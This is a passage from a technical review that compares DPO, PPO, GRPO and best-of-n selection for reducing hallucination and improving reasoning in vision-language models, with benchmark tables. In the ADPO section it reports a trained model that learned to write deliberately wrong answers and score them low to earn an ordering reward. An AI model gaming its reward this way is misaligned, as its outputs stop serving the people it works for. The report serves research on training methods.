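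The table also gives reason to doubt the stable runs as a test of PPO. The VLFeedback reward model was right on only 53 per cent of the RLHF-V pairs, in which people had corrected mistakes, so it may have given PPO little guidance about hallucination. The judge for online DPO was right on 94 per cent, and even LLaVA 1.6-7B, prompted as a judge with no reward-model training, was right on 82 per cent. PPO might have done considerably better with one of these judges as its reward.

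The runs also showed signs of over-optimisation. Those with a higher reward did no better on the benchmarks than those with a lower reward and a smaller KL divergence, and larger values of $\beta$ worked better. LLaVA 1.6 dates from January 2024, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest. But a reward model built on any model can learn a shortcut from edited pairs, and accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset will not reveal it.

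### Stored pairs, fresh pairs and a mixture

On POVID, offline DPO did better than online DPO against hallucination, leading on POPE, MMHALBench-V and object recall. Online DPO did better on open-ended answers, leading by four points on LLaVA-Bench. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that this is because every stored POVID pair taught the model about hallucinations, whereas two fresh answers from the policy may differ mainly in other ways. The mixture of stored and fresh pairs kept most of the benefits of both.

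RLHF-V gave a different result. Offline DPO on its pairs did well on MMHALBench-V but, as described earlier, it cost the model ten points on LLaVA-Bench. Online DPO with RLHF-V's images and questions reached practically the same MMHALBench-V score (3.27 against 3.26) and avoided most of the damage:

| Trained with RLHF-V | POPE | MMHALBench-V | LLaVA-Bench | Object recall | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
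| Offline DPO | 83.9 | 3.26 | 70.6 | 64.3 | 37.2 |
| Online DPO | 85.4 | 3.27 | 79.7 | 68.1 | 41.0 |
| Mixed DPO | 85.6 | 3.16 | 78.5 | 67.8 | 41.1 |

Here, mixing in the stored pairs did not help overall because they provided little extra information. Online DPO still scored slightly below the unaligned model on POPE and three points below it on MM-Vet.

Online DPO also needs a good judge. When the team replaced the 34B judge with LLaVA 1.6-7B, the same model as the policy, the MMHALBench-V score on POVID's questions was 2.72, no better than before alignment, and MM-Vet fell from 43.9 to 40.7.

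Changing the loss could matter as much as using fresh answers. IPO, the squared-error variant of DPO from the text-only experiments, scored 82.3 on LLaVA-Bench when trained offline on POVID's pairs, compared with 82.6 for online DPO. IPO scored slightly higher on MMHALBench-V (3.11 against 2.94). The advantage of online training for open-ended answers in this study may therefore reflect a weakness of the offline DPO loss. It could also be partly noise, because the study ran each method only once.

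### One reward model for PPO and best-of-n

Zang and colleagues avoided one of these problems in 2025 by using a single reward model, IXC-2.5-Reward, for both PPO and best-of-n sampling. They trained it on a much wider range of material than POVID used, including documents, charts, mathematics and video. Their policy was IXC-2.5, from which they had also built the reward model. For PPO they chose mostly general chat and instruction-following prompts, with some from other areas so that the model would keep its existing skills.

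| Version | Average length (tokens) | WildVision | MIA-Bench | MM-MT-Bench | MM-Vet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IXC-2.5 before PPO | – | 37.5 | 80.4 | 3.85 | 45.8 |
| After PPO | 274 | 74.6 | 84.0 | 5.70 | 54.8 |
| After PPO, plus best-of-4 | 283 | 77.7 | 87.3 | 6.03 | 56.3 |
| After PPO with a reward model trained without the length filter | 361 | 76.2 | 87.0 | 5.86 | 56.6 |

WildVision uses questions submitted by real users, MIA-Bench tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two cover conversation and complex open questions. A language model grades the answers in all four.

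PPO doubled the WildVision score, a gain about twelve times as large as the three points that best-of-4 then added. These gains are not a fair comparison of the two methods, because best-of-4 started from a policy that PPO had already trained against the same reward model. The easiest improvements had already been made, and the policy's four answers may also have become more alike. A fair comparison would need best-of-4 from IXC-2.5 before PPO, which Zang and colleagues do not report. They do not report a DPO run either. Their results do show that best-of-n can still improve the score after PPO.

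Answer length also complicates the results. As described earlier, Zang and colleagues removed training pairs whose chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one. When they left those pairs in, the policy's answers became about a third longer and its scores rose on all four benchmarks. The gain was almost as large as that from best-of-4 on MIA-Bench and slightly larger on MM-Vet v2. They did not treat this as an improvement because, they say, the graders favour long answers even when the extra detail is unnecessary. They kept the filter because it made the model more pleasant to use.

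Best-of-4 added only nine tokens on average, so length probably explains little of its gain. The effect of length is harder to judge for PPO because the paper gives no average length for IXC-2.5 before training, but longer answers could explain some of the rise from 37.5 to 74.6. The grading models may also have favoured the same kinds of answers as the reward model. GPT-4o had judged many of the pairs used to train the reward model, and the paper names it as an example of the models that grade these benchmarks.

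Scores changed much less on tests with short answers, where length and style earn no points. The score fell by 0.4 points on MMBench, a general knowledge test, and by 1.7 on ChartQA, which asks about charts. It rose by 3.1 on TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs. PPO therefore seems to have changed mainly how the model writes open-ended answers. None of the reported tests measures hallucination directly, so the study does not show whether PPO would reduce it more than DPO does.

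### Pairs made from the model's own answers

Much of the newer work on hallucination keeps the DPO loss but takes the pairs from the policy itself. Amirloo and colleagues tested this idea fairly cleanly by keeping the chosen answers for 5,000 POVID questions and changing only the source of the rejected ones. In one version, GPT-4V wrote the rejected answers. In another, the policy wrote them while most of the image was hidden, as described in the first section.

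Using the policy's own errors as rejected answers gave better results on most measures. LLaVA-Bench rose from 81.9 to 86.3, object recall from 71.8 to 75.6 and POPE from 88.2 to 88.8. MMHALBench-V fell from 2.93 to 2.71, but it reached 2.99 when the policy generated new rejected answers throughout training.

Using a more capable model to write the chosen answers did not help either. Amirloo and colleagues took these answers from either GPT-4V or LLaVA 1.5-7B, a weaker model than the one they were training. GPT-4 inserted the errors in both cases. The MMHALBench-V scores were 3.02 and 3.01, respectively, and LLaVA 1.5's answers led to slightly higher scores on POPE and LLaVA-Bench. The policy may learn more easily from answers in a familiar style, which would make up for their lower quality.

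Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, explain why the source should matter. Part of their argument follows from the formula for the optimal policy, which implies that a chosen answer the model would almost never write before training remains unlikely afterwards. A small $\beta$ can overcome this, as the earlier example of a one-in-10,000 answer showed, so the argument applies best to answers that are very far from anything the model would write.

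They also argue that training on other models' answers tends to leave the policy's most likely mistake in place. For example, a policy shown a photograph of two dogs might give "three" a probability of 60 per cent, "two" 30 per cent and "seven" 10 per cent. If another model wrote the rejected answer, that answer may be "seven". Removing "seven" and sharing out its probability in proportion raises "three" to 67 per cent and "two" to 33 per cent, so "three" is still the most likely answer and its lead has grown. A rejected answer sampled from the policy would usually be "three", so training would make that mistake less likely.

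The argument is weaker if the stored chosen answer says "two", because training then directly raises the probability of the right word. Offline DPO on POVID's pairs reduced hallucination in the experiments above, so answers from other models can still help, though they may be less effective.

Using the policy's answers creates a new difficulty, since even the better of two answers may contain a hallucination, and DPO would then reinforce it. Yu and colleagues deal with this in four steps:

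1. The current policy writes several answers to each question.
2. A classifier estimates the probability that each answer contains a hallucination. It sees the image, the question and the correct answer, which makes its task easier than the policy's.
3. The answer with the lowest probability becomes the chosen one and the answer with the highest becomes the rejected one. If all the answers fall on the same side of 50 per cent, the question is dropped.
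4. DPO trains on these pairs, with more weight on pairs that the policy can barely tell apart. The updated policy then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

The reported hallucination rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by 50.8 per cent on MMHal-Bench and by an average of 79.5 per cent on Object HalBench. These are large effects, but LLaVA-1.5 is an old model with plenty of room for improvement, and a model can also get a low score on Object HalBench by saying less.

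This version of DPO resembles GRPO. Both sample a group of answers from the current policy and score them, and neither learns from a group in which every answer gets the same score. The main difference is that DPO uses only the best and worst answers, while GRPO uses them all. If sampling from the current policy explains the improvement, PPO and GRPO should benefit too, provided their scorer is as good as this one.

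Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, do without a separate scorer. They use the fact that a policy's log-probability ratio can serve as a reward, which is the relation that DPO is built on. After a round of supervised training, the policy writes several answers to each question, and the method scores each answer by how much more likely the current version of the policy is to write it than the previous version. It computes this twice, once with the image ($r_{\text{image}}$) and once without it ($r_{\text{text}}$), and averages over tokens so that length does not decide the result. The final score is

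$$S = r_{\text{image}} - \gamma \max\big(0,\; r_{\text{text}} - r_{\text{image}}\big)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the size of a penalty for answers that gain more support when the image is missing. Take $\gamma = 1$ and two answers. The first scores 0.30 with the image and 0.10 without it, so its final score is 0.30. The second scores 0.35 with the image but 0.55 without it, and the penalty reduces it to 0.15. The second answer looked better at first, but it seems to rest on what usually goes together in text. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the pair for the next round of DPO.

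The ranking step is the same as in best-of-n, but here it selects training data and the user receives a single answer. Li and colleagues report competitive results on hallucination benchmarks with 5,700 samples and no outside feedback during alignment. A model that hallucinates might also misjudge its own answers, but they argue that DPO needs only the direction of the preference to be right more often than wrong. That seems reasonable for random errors, but each round of training could reinforce a consistent mistake, such as miscounting overlapping objects.

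Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, likewise have the model generate its own pairs, aimed at weaknesses in how it processes the image. They report better benchmark results than strong methods that use human feedback, with a similar amount of data and a similar cost. This is a notable change because human labels were the main advantage of some early datasets. However, the study compares different ways of using preferences and does not test DPO against reinforcement learning.

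### Gains over supervised training

A developer could also train the model to reproduce good answers without using preferences, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Many papers compare a model before and after DPO, so some of the improvement they report might come from more training. Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) checked this in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* by giving both methods the same 20,000 images and questions. They used the chosen answers for supervised fine-tuning, and both the chosen and rejected answers for DPO.

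The experiments used models built from Qwen2.5 language models and SigLIP2 vision encoders of several sizes, tested on 16 benchmarks. DPO did better, especially when the answer depended on visual detail. With one of the encoders, it led by 4.2 points on questions about charts and text in images and by 2.4 points on questions that require close inspection of a picture. On questions that depend more on scientific or mathematical knowledge, the difference was only about 0.3 points.

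DPO also needed less data. In a smaller model, DPO on 3,000 pairs gave an average score of 60.4, while supervised training on 40,000 examples gave 59.5. Comparing the number of examples is not quite fair, because each DPO example includes a second answer. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving supervised training some way to use the rejected answers too.

To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers removed the vision encoders from the trained models and tested them separately. An encoder from a model trained with DPO was better at recognising objects in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by almost two points in some cases. It was also better at telling which part of a picture belonged to which object. One of the training pairs suggests why. Both answers mention curtains on a window, but one describes a floral pattern and the other describes them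 as white. Supervised training rewards every word of the chosen answer, including the parts on which both answers agree. DPO depends on the difference between the two answers, so more of its training signal concerns the curtains' appearance.

Song and colleagues, who count DPO as a form of reinforcement learning, then repeated the comparison with GRPO and PPO:

| Method | Model | Average after supervised training | Average after the method | Gain (points) |
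|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B with SigLIP2-L | 59.4 | 61.0 | 1.6 |
| GRPO | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 62.8 | 65.9 | 3.1 |
| PPO | LLaVA-1.0-7B | 33.1 | 34.6 | 1.5 |

The gains cannot be used to rank the three methods because the experiments used different models and training data. The GRPO result also lacks a score for the model before either kind of training. The experiment's code was designed for drawing boxes around objects, and supervised training on such a narrow task can damage other skills. Some of the 3.1 points might therefore come from GRPO avoiding that damage rather than improving the model.

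The PPO row comes from LLaVA-RLHF, which is the name of a published model as well as the dataset of crowdworkers' choices described earlier. Song and colleagues compared this released model with one they trained on the project's supervised data, and did not run PPO themselves. PPO used a reward model with 13 billion parameters to train a policy with 7 billion, whereas supervised training used no larger model. Song and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring their DPO experiment, which needed no reward model.

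Their survey of earlier work helps explain why there are so few direct comparisons. Of the 14 projects they list, 11 used DPO, two used PPO and one used GRPO. DPO can use almost the same data as supervised training, while GRPO is easiest to apply when a program can check the answer. The next section covers experiments on that kind of task, which provide more evidence about reinforcement learning.

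### DPO against GRPO on hallucination

*Staying VIGILant* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO and GRPO on hallucination, starting from a weakness the two methods share. A model can often guess that there is a chair beside a table without looking at the image, and both methods may reward the guess if it is correct. Such training improves the answer but does not necessarily teach the model to use the image.

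Their method, VIGIL, adds a second term to DPO. It takes the chosen answer and computes the log-probability ratio $s$ twice, once normally and once with the text part of the model blocked from attending to the image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{visual}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_{\text{seeing}}(y_c) - s_{\text{blind}}(y_c)\,]\big)$$

The loss falls when training raises the answer's probability more with the image than without it. If the ratios with and without the image rise by the same amount, the loss does not change, so greater confidence in an answer guessed without the image does not reduce it. The method gives this term less weight for answers that already depend strongly on the image.

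For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the reported scores are as follows. MathVista tests mathematical reasoning about pictures.

| Method | POPE, adversarial | MMHal-Bench | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 80.5 | 34.5 | 48.2 |
| DPO | 82.8 | 36.8 | 48.0 |
| GRPO | 84.1 | 37.5 | 50.1 |
| VIGIL | 86.9 | 40.2 | 49.5 |

GRPO scored higher than ordinary DPO on all three tests but lower than VIGIL on the two that measure hallucination. Its reward was accuracy on POPE, which should have given it an advantage there, yet VIGIL scored almost three points higher. On these figures, changing what DPO compares made a larger difference than replacing it with GRPO. Xiao and colleagues add that GRPO could in principle use the same contrast between seeing and blind answers, but that generating and scoring the additional answers would take a lot of computation.

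The paper gives a second model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, exactly the same adversarial POPE scores as the first model for supervised training, DPO, another DPO variant and VIGIL. Two different models are very unlikely to agree to the first decimal place in all four cases, so one set may be a copying error. DPO and GRPO also learned from different feedback, DPO from preference pairs and GRPO from right and wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. GRPO's lead of 1.3 points over DPO on POPE is therefore weak evidence that it is better at reducing hallucination.

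## Experiments on visual reasoning with checkable answers

Many questions about images have a single answer that a program can check, such as the size of an angle in a diagram or the letter of a multiple-choice option. A rule that gives 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one can then replace the learned reward model in training. The rule can also be used to build DPO pairs, with a correct solution marked as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. It doesn't favour long or fluent answers, but it also gives 1 to a wrong argument that happens to reach the right answer.

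The rule is less useful for best-of-n, because users don't supply the correct answer with their questions. Instead, the system can choose among its candidates by using a reward model, having the model score its own answers, or taking a majority vote, which returns the most common final answer. Voting takes almost no compute beyond generating the samples, so a reward model is worth running only if it is more accurate.

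### Preference training and best-of-8 in InternVL3

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3*, measured the effects of preference training and selection on seven models with 1 to 78 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with mixed preference optimisation (MPO), which adds two terms to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = w_p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + w_q\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}} + w_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{generation}}$$

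The weights $w$ set the balance between the losses. The quality loss treats each solution separately, using $-\log\sigma(\beta s(y_c) - \delta)$ for the chosen solution and $-\log\sigma(\delta - \beta s(y_r))$ for the rejected one, where $\delta$ is a running average of earlier rewards. The generation loss is the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen solution, which counteracts DPO's tendency to make chosen answers less likely. It differs between the two earlier cases that had the same DPO loss, because the chosen answer is about 20 times as likely in one as in the other.

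For selection, the team sampled eight solutions per question and scored them with VisualPRM, a process reward model with 8 billion parameters. The model takes the image, the question and the solution one step at a time, and gives the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the average of these probabilities. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks of mathematics, logic and expert knowledge.

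| InternVL3 size | Before MPO | After MPO | After MPO, best-of-8 | Gain from MPO | Further gain from best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6 | 25.1 | 35.0 | 0.5 | 9.9 |
| 2B | 30.7 | 32.4 | 41.7 | 1.7 | 9.3 |
| 8B | 41.4 | 44.3 | 50.2 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| 9B | 41.6 | 43.1 | 49.4 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| 14B | 46.2 | 49.9 | 53.8 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| 38B | 48.3 | 52.8 | 56.6 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 78B | 50.5 | 54.6 | 56.5 | 4.1 | 1.9 |

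Preference training helped large models more, while selection helped small ones more. The 8B, 38B and 78B models wrote the solutions used to train all seven models, so the smallest models learned from text they would rarely produce. This may partly explain why preference training helped them less. However, the 14B model also learned from other models' solutions and still gained 3.7 points.

The second pattern is probably related to the selector's size. VisualPRM is eight times as large as the smallest model and about a tenth as large as the largest. With the 78B model, best-of-8 did not change the score on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge, and lowered the score on MathVision, a mathematics test, from 43.1 to 40.8.

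The large gain for the 1B model also comes from an inefficient use of compute. Generating eight solutions with the 1B model and processing them all with an 8B selector takes roughly nine times the arithmetic of generating one solution with the 8B model, if we ignore the image and the question. The 8B model scores 44.3 with one solution, while the 1B model with its selector scores 35.0.

Zhu and colleagues applied best-of-8 only after MPO, so the table can't show which method would have helped more from the same starting point. They also don't report results for majority voting or for replacing MPO with an equal amount of extra supervised training.

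### Offline, online and combined training

The next model in the series, described in *InternVL3.5* (2025), adds online reinforcement learning. The team first trained it with MPO on about 200,000 stored pairs and then with GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation) on about 70,000 questions, a combination they call Cascade RL.

GSPO computes advantages as GRPO does but clips whole answers instead of tokens. It uses the geometric mean of an answer's token ratios $\rho$. If an answer has two tokens with ratios of 1.5 and 0.67, the mean is about 1, so the first token's high ratio doesn't trigger clipping. The team left out the KL penalty. Omitting it is less risky when a rule computes the reward than when a learned reward model does.

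For each online question, between 20 and 80 per cent of the stored solutions were correct. Choosing questions in this range avoids most groups in which every answer earns the same reward, from which neither GSPO nor GRPO can learn. With eight answers per group, the chance that all the rewards are the same is 85 per cent when the model's success rate on a question is 2 per cent, 17 per cent when it is 20 per cent, and under 1 per cent when it is 50 per cent.

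*InternVL3.5* compares the two stages, MPO and GSPO, separately and in sequence. MPO alone took little computation, while GSPO alone scored higher but took far more. MPO followed by GSPO scored highest, with about half the GPU-hours of GSPO alone. The paper's explanation is that a model already improved offline produces better samples, trains more stably and needs fewer online steps.

This is the most direct evidence so far that offline and online training complement each other, and it fits the theory that stored pairs are most useful near the start of training. But the cost comparison depends on the stored solutions, which the team took from an existing dataset and also used to choose the online questions. A developer without such a dataset would first have to generate and check the solutions, which can be the largest part of the cost of DPO.

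*InternVL3.5* still uses best-of-n with a newer version of VisualPRM for reasoning questions. The team found no significant benefit from extra computation at inference on tests of perception and understanding.

### Process reward models against a vote

Ong, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*, included majority voting, which is missing from the InternVL3 results. They trained reward models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 290,000 solutions, in which a stronger model, o4-mini, had judged each step.

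VisualPRM's developers labelled each step differently, by sampling several ways of finishing the solution and counting how many reached the correct answer. This measures whether the model can still get the answer right, not whether the step is true, since a model may misread a colour and recover, or guess the right option. Ong and colleagues found that on incorrect solutions, labels of this kind agreed with o4-mini's only about 20 per cent of the time. Reward models trained on o4-mini's labels selected better answers.

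The team tried three ways of using a reward model:

- **Step by step:** sample several candidates for the next step, keep the best and continue from there.
- **Average over steps:** sample complete solutions, score every step and average the scores, as VisualPRM does.
- **Whole solution:** sample complete solutions and give each a single score.

Scoring the whole solution worked best overall, although the reward models were trained to score individual steps. Choosing step by step did worst in most cases and sometimes did worse than generating a single answer, perhaps because an early mistake carries through to the end. This differs from the image descriptions above, where choosing each sentence separately beat best-of-n on whole descriptions. A sentence in a description can be right even if the previous one was wrong, but this is rarely true of a step in a proof.

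Averaging has a weakness too, because high ratings on other steps can offset a step that is almost certainly wrong. For example, a solution with four steps rated 0.95 and one rated 0.10 averages 0.78, so it beats a solution whose five steps are all rated 0.75. Ong and colleagues found that averaging tended to let incorrect solutions through.

The paper's headline results use two versions of the reward model, trained on different selections of the data, and report the better score for each benchmark. The table below uses only one version of the 7B reward model, trained on all the data. Scores are averages over four benchmarks: MMMU, MathVista and two sets of visual puzzles.

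| Model that writes the answers | One answer | Majority vote | Reward model, whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.2 | 53.5 | 54.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 47.7 | 53.2 | 55.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 51.3 | 59.7 | 59.2 |

Most of the improvement over a single answer comes from sampling several answers and choosing the most common one. The reward model adds half a point over this vote for the first model and 2.4 points for the second, but does slightly worse than the vote for the third. Ong and colleagues argue that reward models bring out hidden reasoning ability in strong models, but the vote brings out the same ability in Gemma3-27B, so the effect is mainly due to sampling.

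VisualPRM was also tested on four models outside the InternVL family. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score on one set of puzzles from 46.2 to 62.9, but lowered its MMMU score from 66.0 to 62.4. On MathVista, none of the four models gained more than a little. VisualPRM was trained on solutions written by InternVL models, which may be why it helped those models more consistently.

MiniCPM-V 2.6 gained little from any of this. With the 7B reward model, it improved by an average of 2.0 points over five benchmarks, while the Qwen and Gemma models improved by 4.0 to 8.9. Ong and colleagues noticed that MiniCPM-V was more likely to reach the right answer when it wrote its reasoning in Mandarin Chinese, so its small gain may have come from the candidate answers rather than the reward model's selection. They tried to make the model reason in Chinese, but this brought little systematic improvement, and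 the explanation remains a guess.

### Crossing generators with selectors

Testing whether the benefits of training and selection add up requires combining both trained and untrained generators with the same selectors. *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (Qiu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. Its method, ADPO, is a form of GRPO, not DPO, despite the name. It trains one model to write an answer and then a score between 0 and 1 for that answer.

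The first attempt rewarded the model for giving high scores to right answers and low scores to wrong ones. Most answers were right, so within 17 training steps the model was giving nearly every answer a score of 1. ADPO rewards the ordering of the scores instead. It compares each right answer with each wrong one, and an answer's reward is the fraction of its comparisons in which the right answer has the higher score. Suppose a group has two right answers with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The answers scored 0.9 and 0.2 are ordered correctly in both of their comparisons, so they earn 1. The other two earn 0.5 because the right answer scored 0.6 ranks below the wrong one scored 0.7.

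Adding this reward to the reward for correctness caused another problem. The model learned to write an obviously wrong answer and give it a very low score, which easily earned the reward for ordering. Qiu and colleagues therefore computed two separate advantages. The correctness advantage changes only the tokens of the answer, and the ordering advantage changes only the tokens of the score.

The experiments used three models as generators (the original model, a GRPO version and an ADPO version). The same three models also served as selectors, with 4, 8 and 12 samples. The table shows the results with the ADPO model as selector. In ReasonSeg, the model must locate the object a question refers to, and the score measures overlap with the correct region. In AndroidControl, the model must give the next action in a phone app.

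| Generator | MathVista, one answer | MathVista, best-of-8 | ReasonSeg, one answer | ReasonSeg, best-of-8 | AndroidControl, one answer | AndroidControl, best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.9 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 57.9 | 61.3 | 64.7 |
| GRPO | 62.2 | 60.5 | 59.5 | 61.1 | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| ADPO | 62.4 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 61.2 | 70.9 | 72.7 |

The effect of combining GRPO training with selection varied by benchmark. On AndroidControl, GRPO alone gained 9.7 points and selection alone gained 3.4, but together they gained only 10.1. On ReasonSeg, the separate gains were 2.3 and 0.7 points, and the combined gain was 3.9, more than their sum. On MathVista, selection made both the original model and the GRPO model worse.

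On MathVista, ADPO was a better selector than the original model only for its own answers. It was no better at selecting among the other two generators' answers, so it had not become a better judge of mathematics in general. Its score may depend on having just written the reasoning that leads to the answer. Using one model also takes less time than adding a separate judge. With eight samples on MathVista, ADPO took 2.6 seconds per question, compared with 5.6 for a GRPO model with a separate GRPO judge and 2.1 for a GRPO model with a majority vote.

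The vote again did better than most of the selectors. On MathVista with eight samples, it scored 60.1 for the original model and 62.9 for the GRPO model, ahead of all three selectors in both cases.

The result was different with MM-Verifier, a selector trained on mathematical data. Choosing among answers from the original model, it scored 59.8 with 4 samples, 62.5 with 8 and 64.1 with 12. The score with 12 samples is higher than both a single GRPO answer (62.2) and a vote over 12 GRPO answers (63.4). So with a good enough selector, best-of-n can match reinforcement learning without further training of the model itself.

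The gaps between methods are small. MathVista's usual test set has 1,000 questions, so a score near 62 has a 95 per cent margin of error of about three points. The margin of error on the difference between two methods is smaller when they usually succeed on the same questions, but a gap of one or two points could still be due to chance. Qiu and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which makes candidates very similar and probably understates how much selection can help.

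### Small models and the number of samples

Baxevanakis and Yang (2026), in *Nika at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning*, tested selectors on 4,651 multiple-choice school exam questions in 11 languages, a larger set than most of those above. The models had to fit on a single GPU.

The experiment used eight answers per question, and a selector could overrule the most common answer only when four or fewer of the eight agreed on it. The selector was either the 7B reward model of Ong and colleagues or the answering model itself, prompted to criticise each solution.

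| Model that writes the answers | Majority vote | Reward model | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.60 | 66.05 | 65.60 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.49 | 81.40 | 81.01 |

None of the selectors significantly improved on the vote. With the newer model, the reward model corrected 51 wrong answers but made 55 correct ones wrong. A search that used the reward model at every step used 8.7 times as much computation as the vote and scored 0.39 points lower.

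Two simpler changes had larger effects. Replacing Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the newer and smaller Qwen3.5-4B added 11.4 points at the same settings. Doubling the length limit from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens added 3.7 points, because many solutions had been cut off before they reached an answer. Some apparent gains from sampling may therefore come from having eight chances to finish an answer. Doubling the number of samples from 8 to 16 added only 0.15 points.

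Voting also depends on errors being independent. If a model misreads the same character every time, more samples only add votes for the same mistake. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer in all eight samples for 22.3 per cent of the Chinese questions, compared with 15 per cent or less in the other languages, and voting lowered its Chinese score by 2.8 points.

Jeddi, Le and colleagues (2026), in *AVIS*, vary the number of samples from question to question. Their reasoning starts from the probability that a majority of $K$ independent answers is correct when each is correct with probability $p$ (for odd $K$):

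$$P(p,K) = \sum_{j=(K+1)/2}^{K} \binom{K}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{K-j}$$

A majority vote over seven answers raises a success rate of 95 per cent to nearly 100, 80 to 97 and 60 to 71, but lowers 40 to 29 and 10 to 0.3. Extra samples are most useful on questions that the model usually gets right but sometimes misses. The formula underestimates the success rate when wrong answers differ from one another, since the right answer can then win with less than half the votes. A selector can help most on questions where the right answer is in the minority.

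AVIS uses a small network to predict from the image whether the model is likely to succeed, and draws one, three, five or seven answers. It also removes image tokens that carry little new information. Together, these changes raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on image benchmarks by 3 per cent and cut computation by 52 per cent, compared with one answer from the full image.

Most of that saving came from removing image tokens. With 75 per cent of the tokens removed in both cases, drawing an adaptive number of samples used 11 to 29 per cent less computation than always drawing five. The score rose on one of five benchmarks, was practically unchanged on another and fell on three. The predictor doesn't take the question as input, so it can't distinguish an easy question about an image from a hard one.

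The timings from Jeddi and colleagues also confirm that extra samples can add little time when they share the processing of the image. Generating five answers to each of 100 questions took 810 seconds, compared with 795 seconds for one answer each. Seven answers required between 1.05 and 2.04 times as much arithmetic as one.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Reinforcement learning improves a model's first answer, and it might do so in two ways. It could teach the model to solve problems it could not solve before, as it did for programs that learned to play Go. Or it could make the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, which best-of-n would also find with enough samples and a good selector.

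Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue for the second view. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct. This is the score best-of-k would reach with a perfect selector. They tested models on text-only mathematics, code and visual reasoning. For visual reasoning, they compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a GRPO-trained version on MathVista and MathVision.

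The trained models scored higher when $k$ was small. As $k$ grew, the untrained models overtook them, on the visual benchmarks as well as the others. In one text-only example, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters outscored its trained version by about 9 per cent at $k = 128$.

Suppose a model solves problem A 30 per cent of the time and problem B 2 per cent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 per cent and zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 16 to 45 per cent. With 128 attempts, the untrained model almost always solves A and solves B 92 per cent of the time, while the trained model solves only A. The success rate on B can fall because correct answers to B rarely appear among the training samples, and training on A can make them rarer still.

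Yue and colleagues also found that the trained models' solutions were already within the untrained models' range, judging by how likely the untrained models were to produce them. Six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO, gave similar results. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions extended the range of problems a model could solve.

Pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses, which become more likely with more attempts. Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest text problems by hand. Of 25 that the untrained model had answered correctly at least once, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. Luck therefore doesn't explain the result on those problems, but the sample is small. Lucky guesses are a bigger problem for multiple-choice questions about images, since random guessing among four options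 has a 99 per cent chance of finding the right one within 16 attempts.

The result is also limited in scope, because the visual evidence comes from one model and its trained version, and the training runs date from early 2025. Yue and colleagues restrict their conclusion to the methods then in use and suggest that longer training, or training with several turns of interaction with an environment, might add new abilities. Bagirov and colleagues found the same narrowing when they trained a coding model with GRPO, but the pattern is not evidence of a ceiling in all cases.

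For someone deploying a model, the more important objection is that no perfect selector exists when the answer is unknown. In the example, the untrained model can solve B, but the right answer would receive two or three of 128 votes. A fairer practical test compares one answer from a trained model with a realistic selection from the untrained one. The results of Jeddi and colleagues make this possible for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and three models trained with reinforcement learning in the style of GRPO:

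| Model | MathVista | MathVision | MME | MMStar | CVBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one answer | 67.5 | 22.4 | 2263 | 62.0 | 70.6 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, vote over seven | 70.2 | 31.6 | 2397 | 66.4 | 75.5 | 84.8 |
| VL-Rethinker, one answer | 72.2 | 33.2 | 2328 | 64.6 | 76.9 | 82.9 |
| Vision-R1, one answer | 68.5 | 39.5 | 2408 | 63.4 | 72.7 | 88.5 |
| OpenVLThinker, one answer | 68.7 | 27.9 | 2291 | 65.0 | 72.9 | 82.6 |

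Voting over the untrained model's answers, which requires no reward model, does better in 12 of the 18 comparisons. It does better than OpenVLThinker on every benchmark and better than each of the other two on half of them. The four tests on the right cover general questions about images, where training for reasoning may help less.

MathVision is the hardest of the six tests for the untrained model, and two of the three trained models still beat voting on it, Vision-R1 by almost eight points. The voting scores are erratic (29.9 with three answers, 27.0 with five and 31.6 with seven), so VL-Rethinker's lead of 1.6 points means little. Vision-R1's lead is less likely to be noise. Voting is weakest on hard questions like these because the right answer is often in the minority.

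## Experiments on image generators that predict tokens

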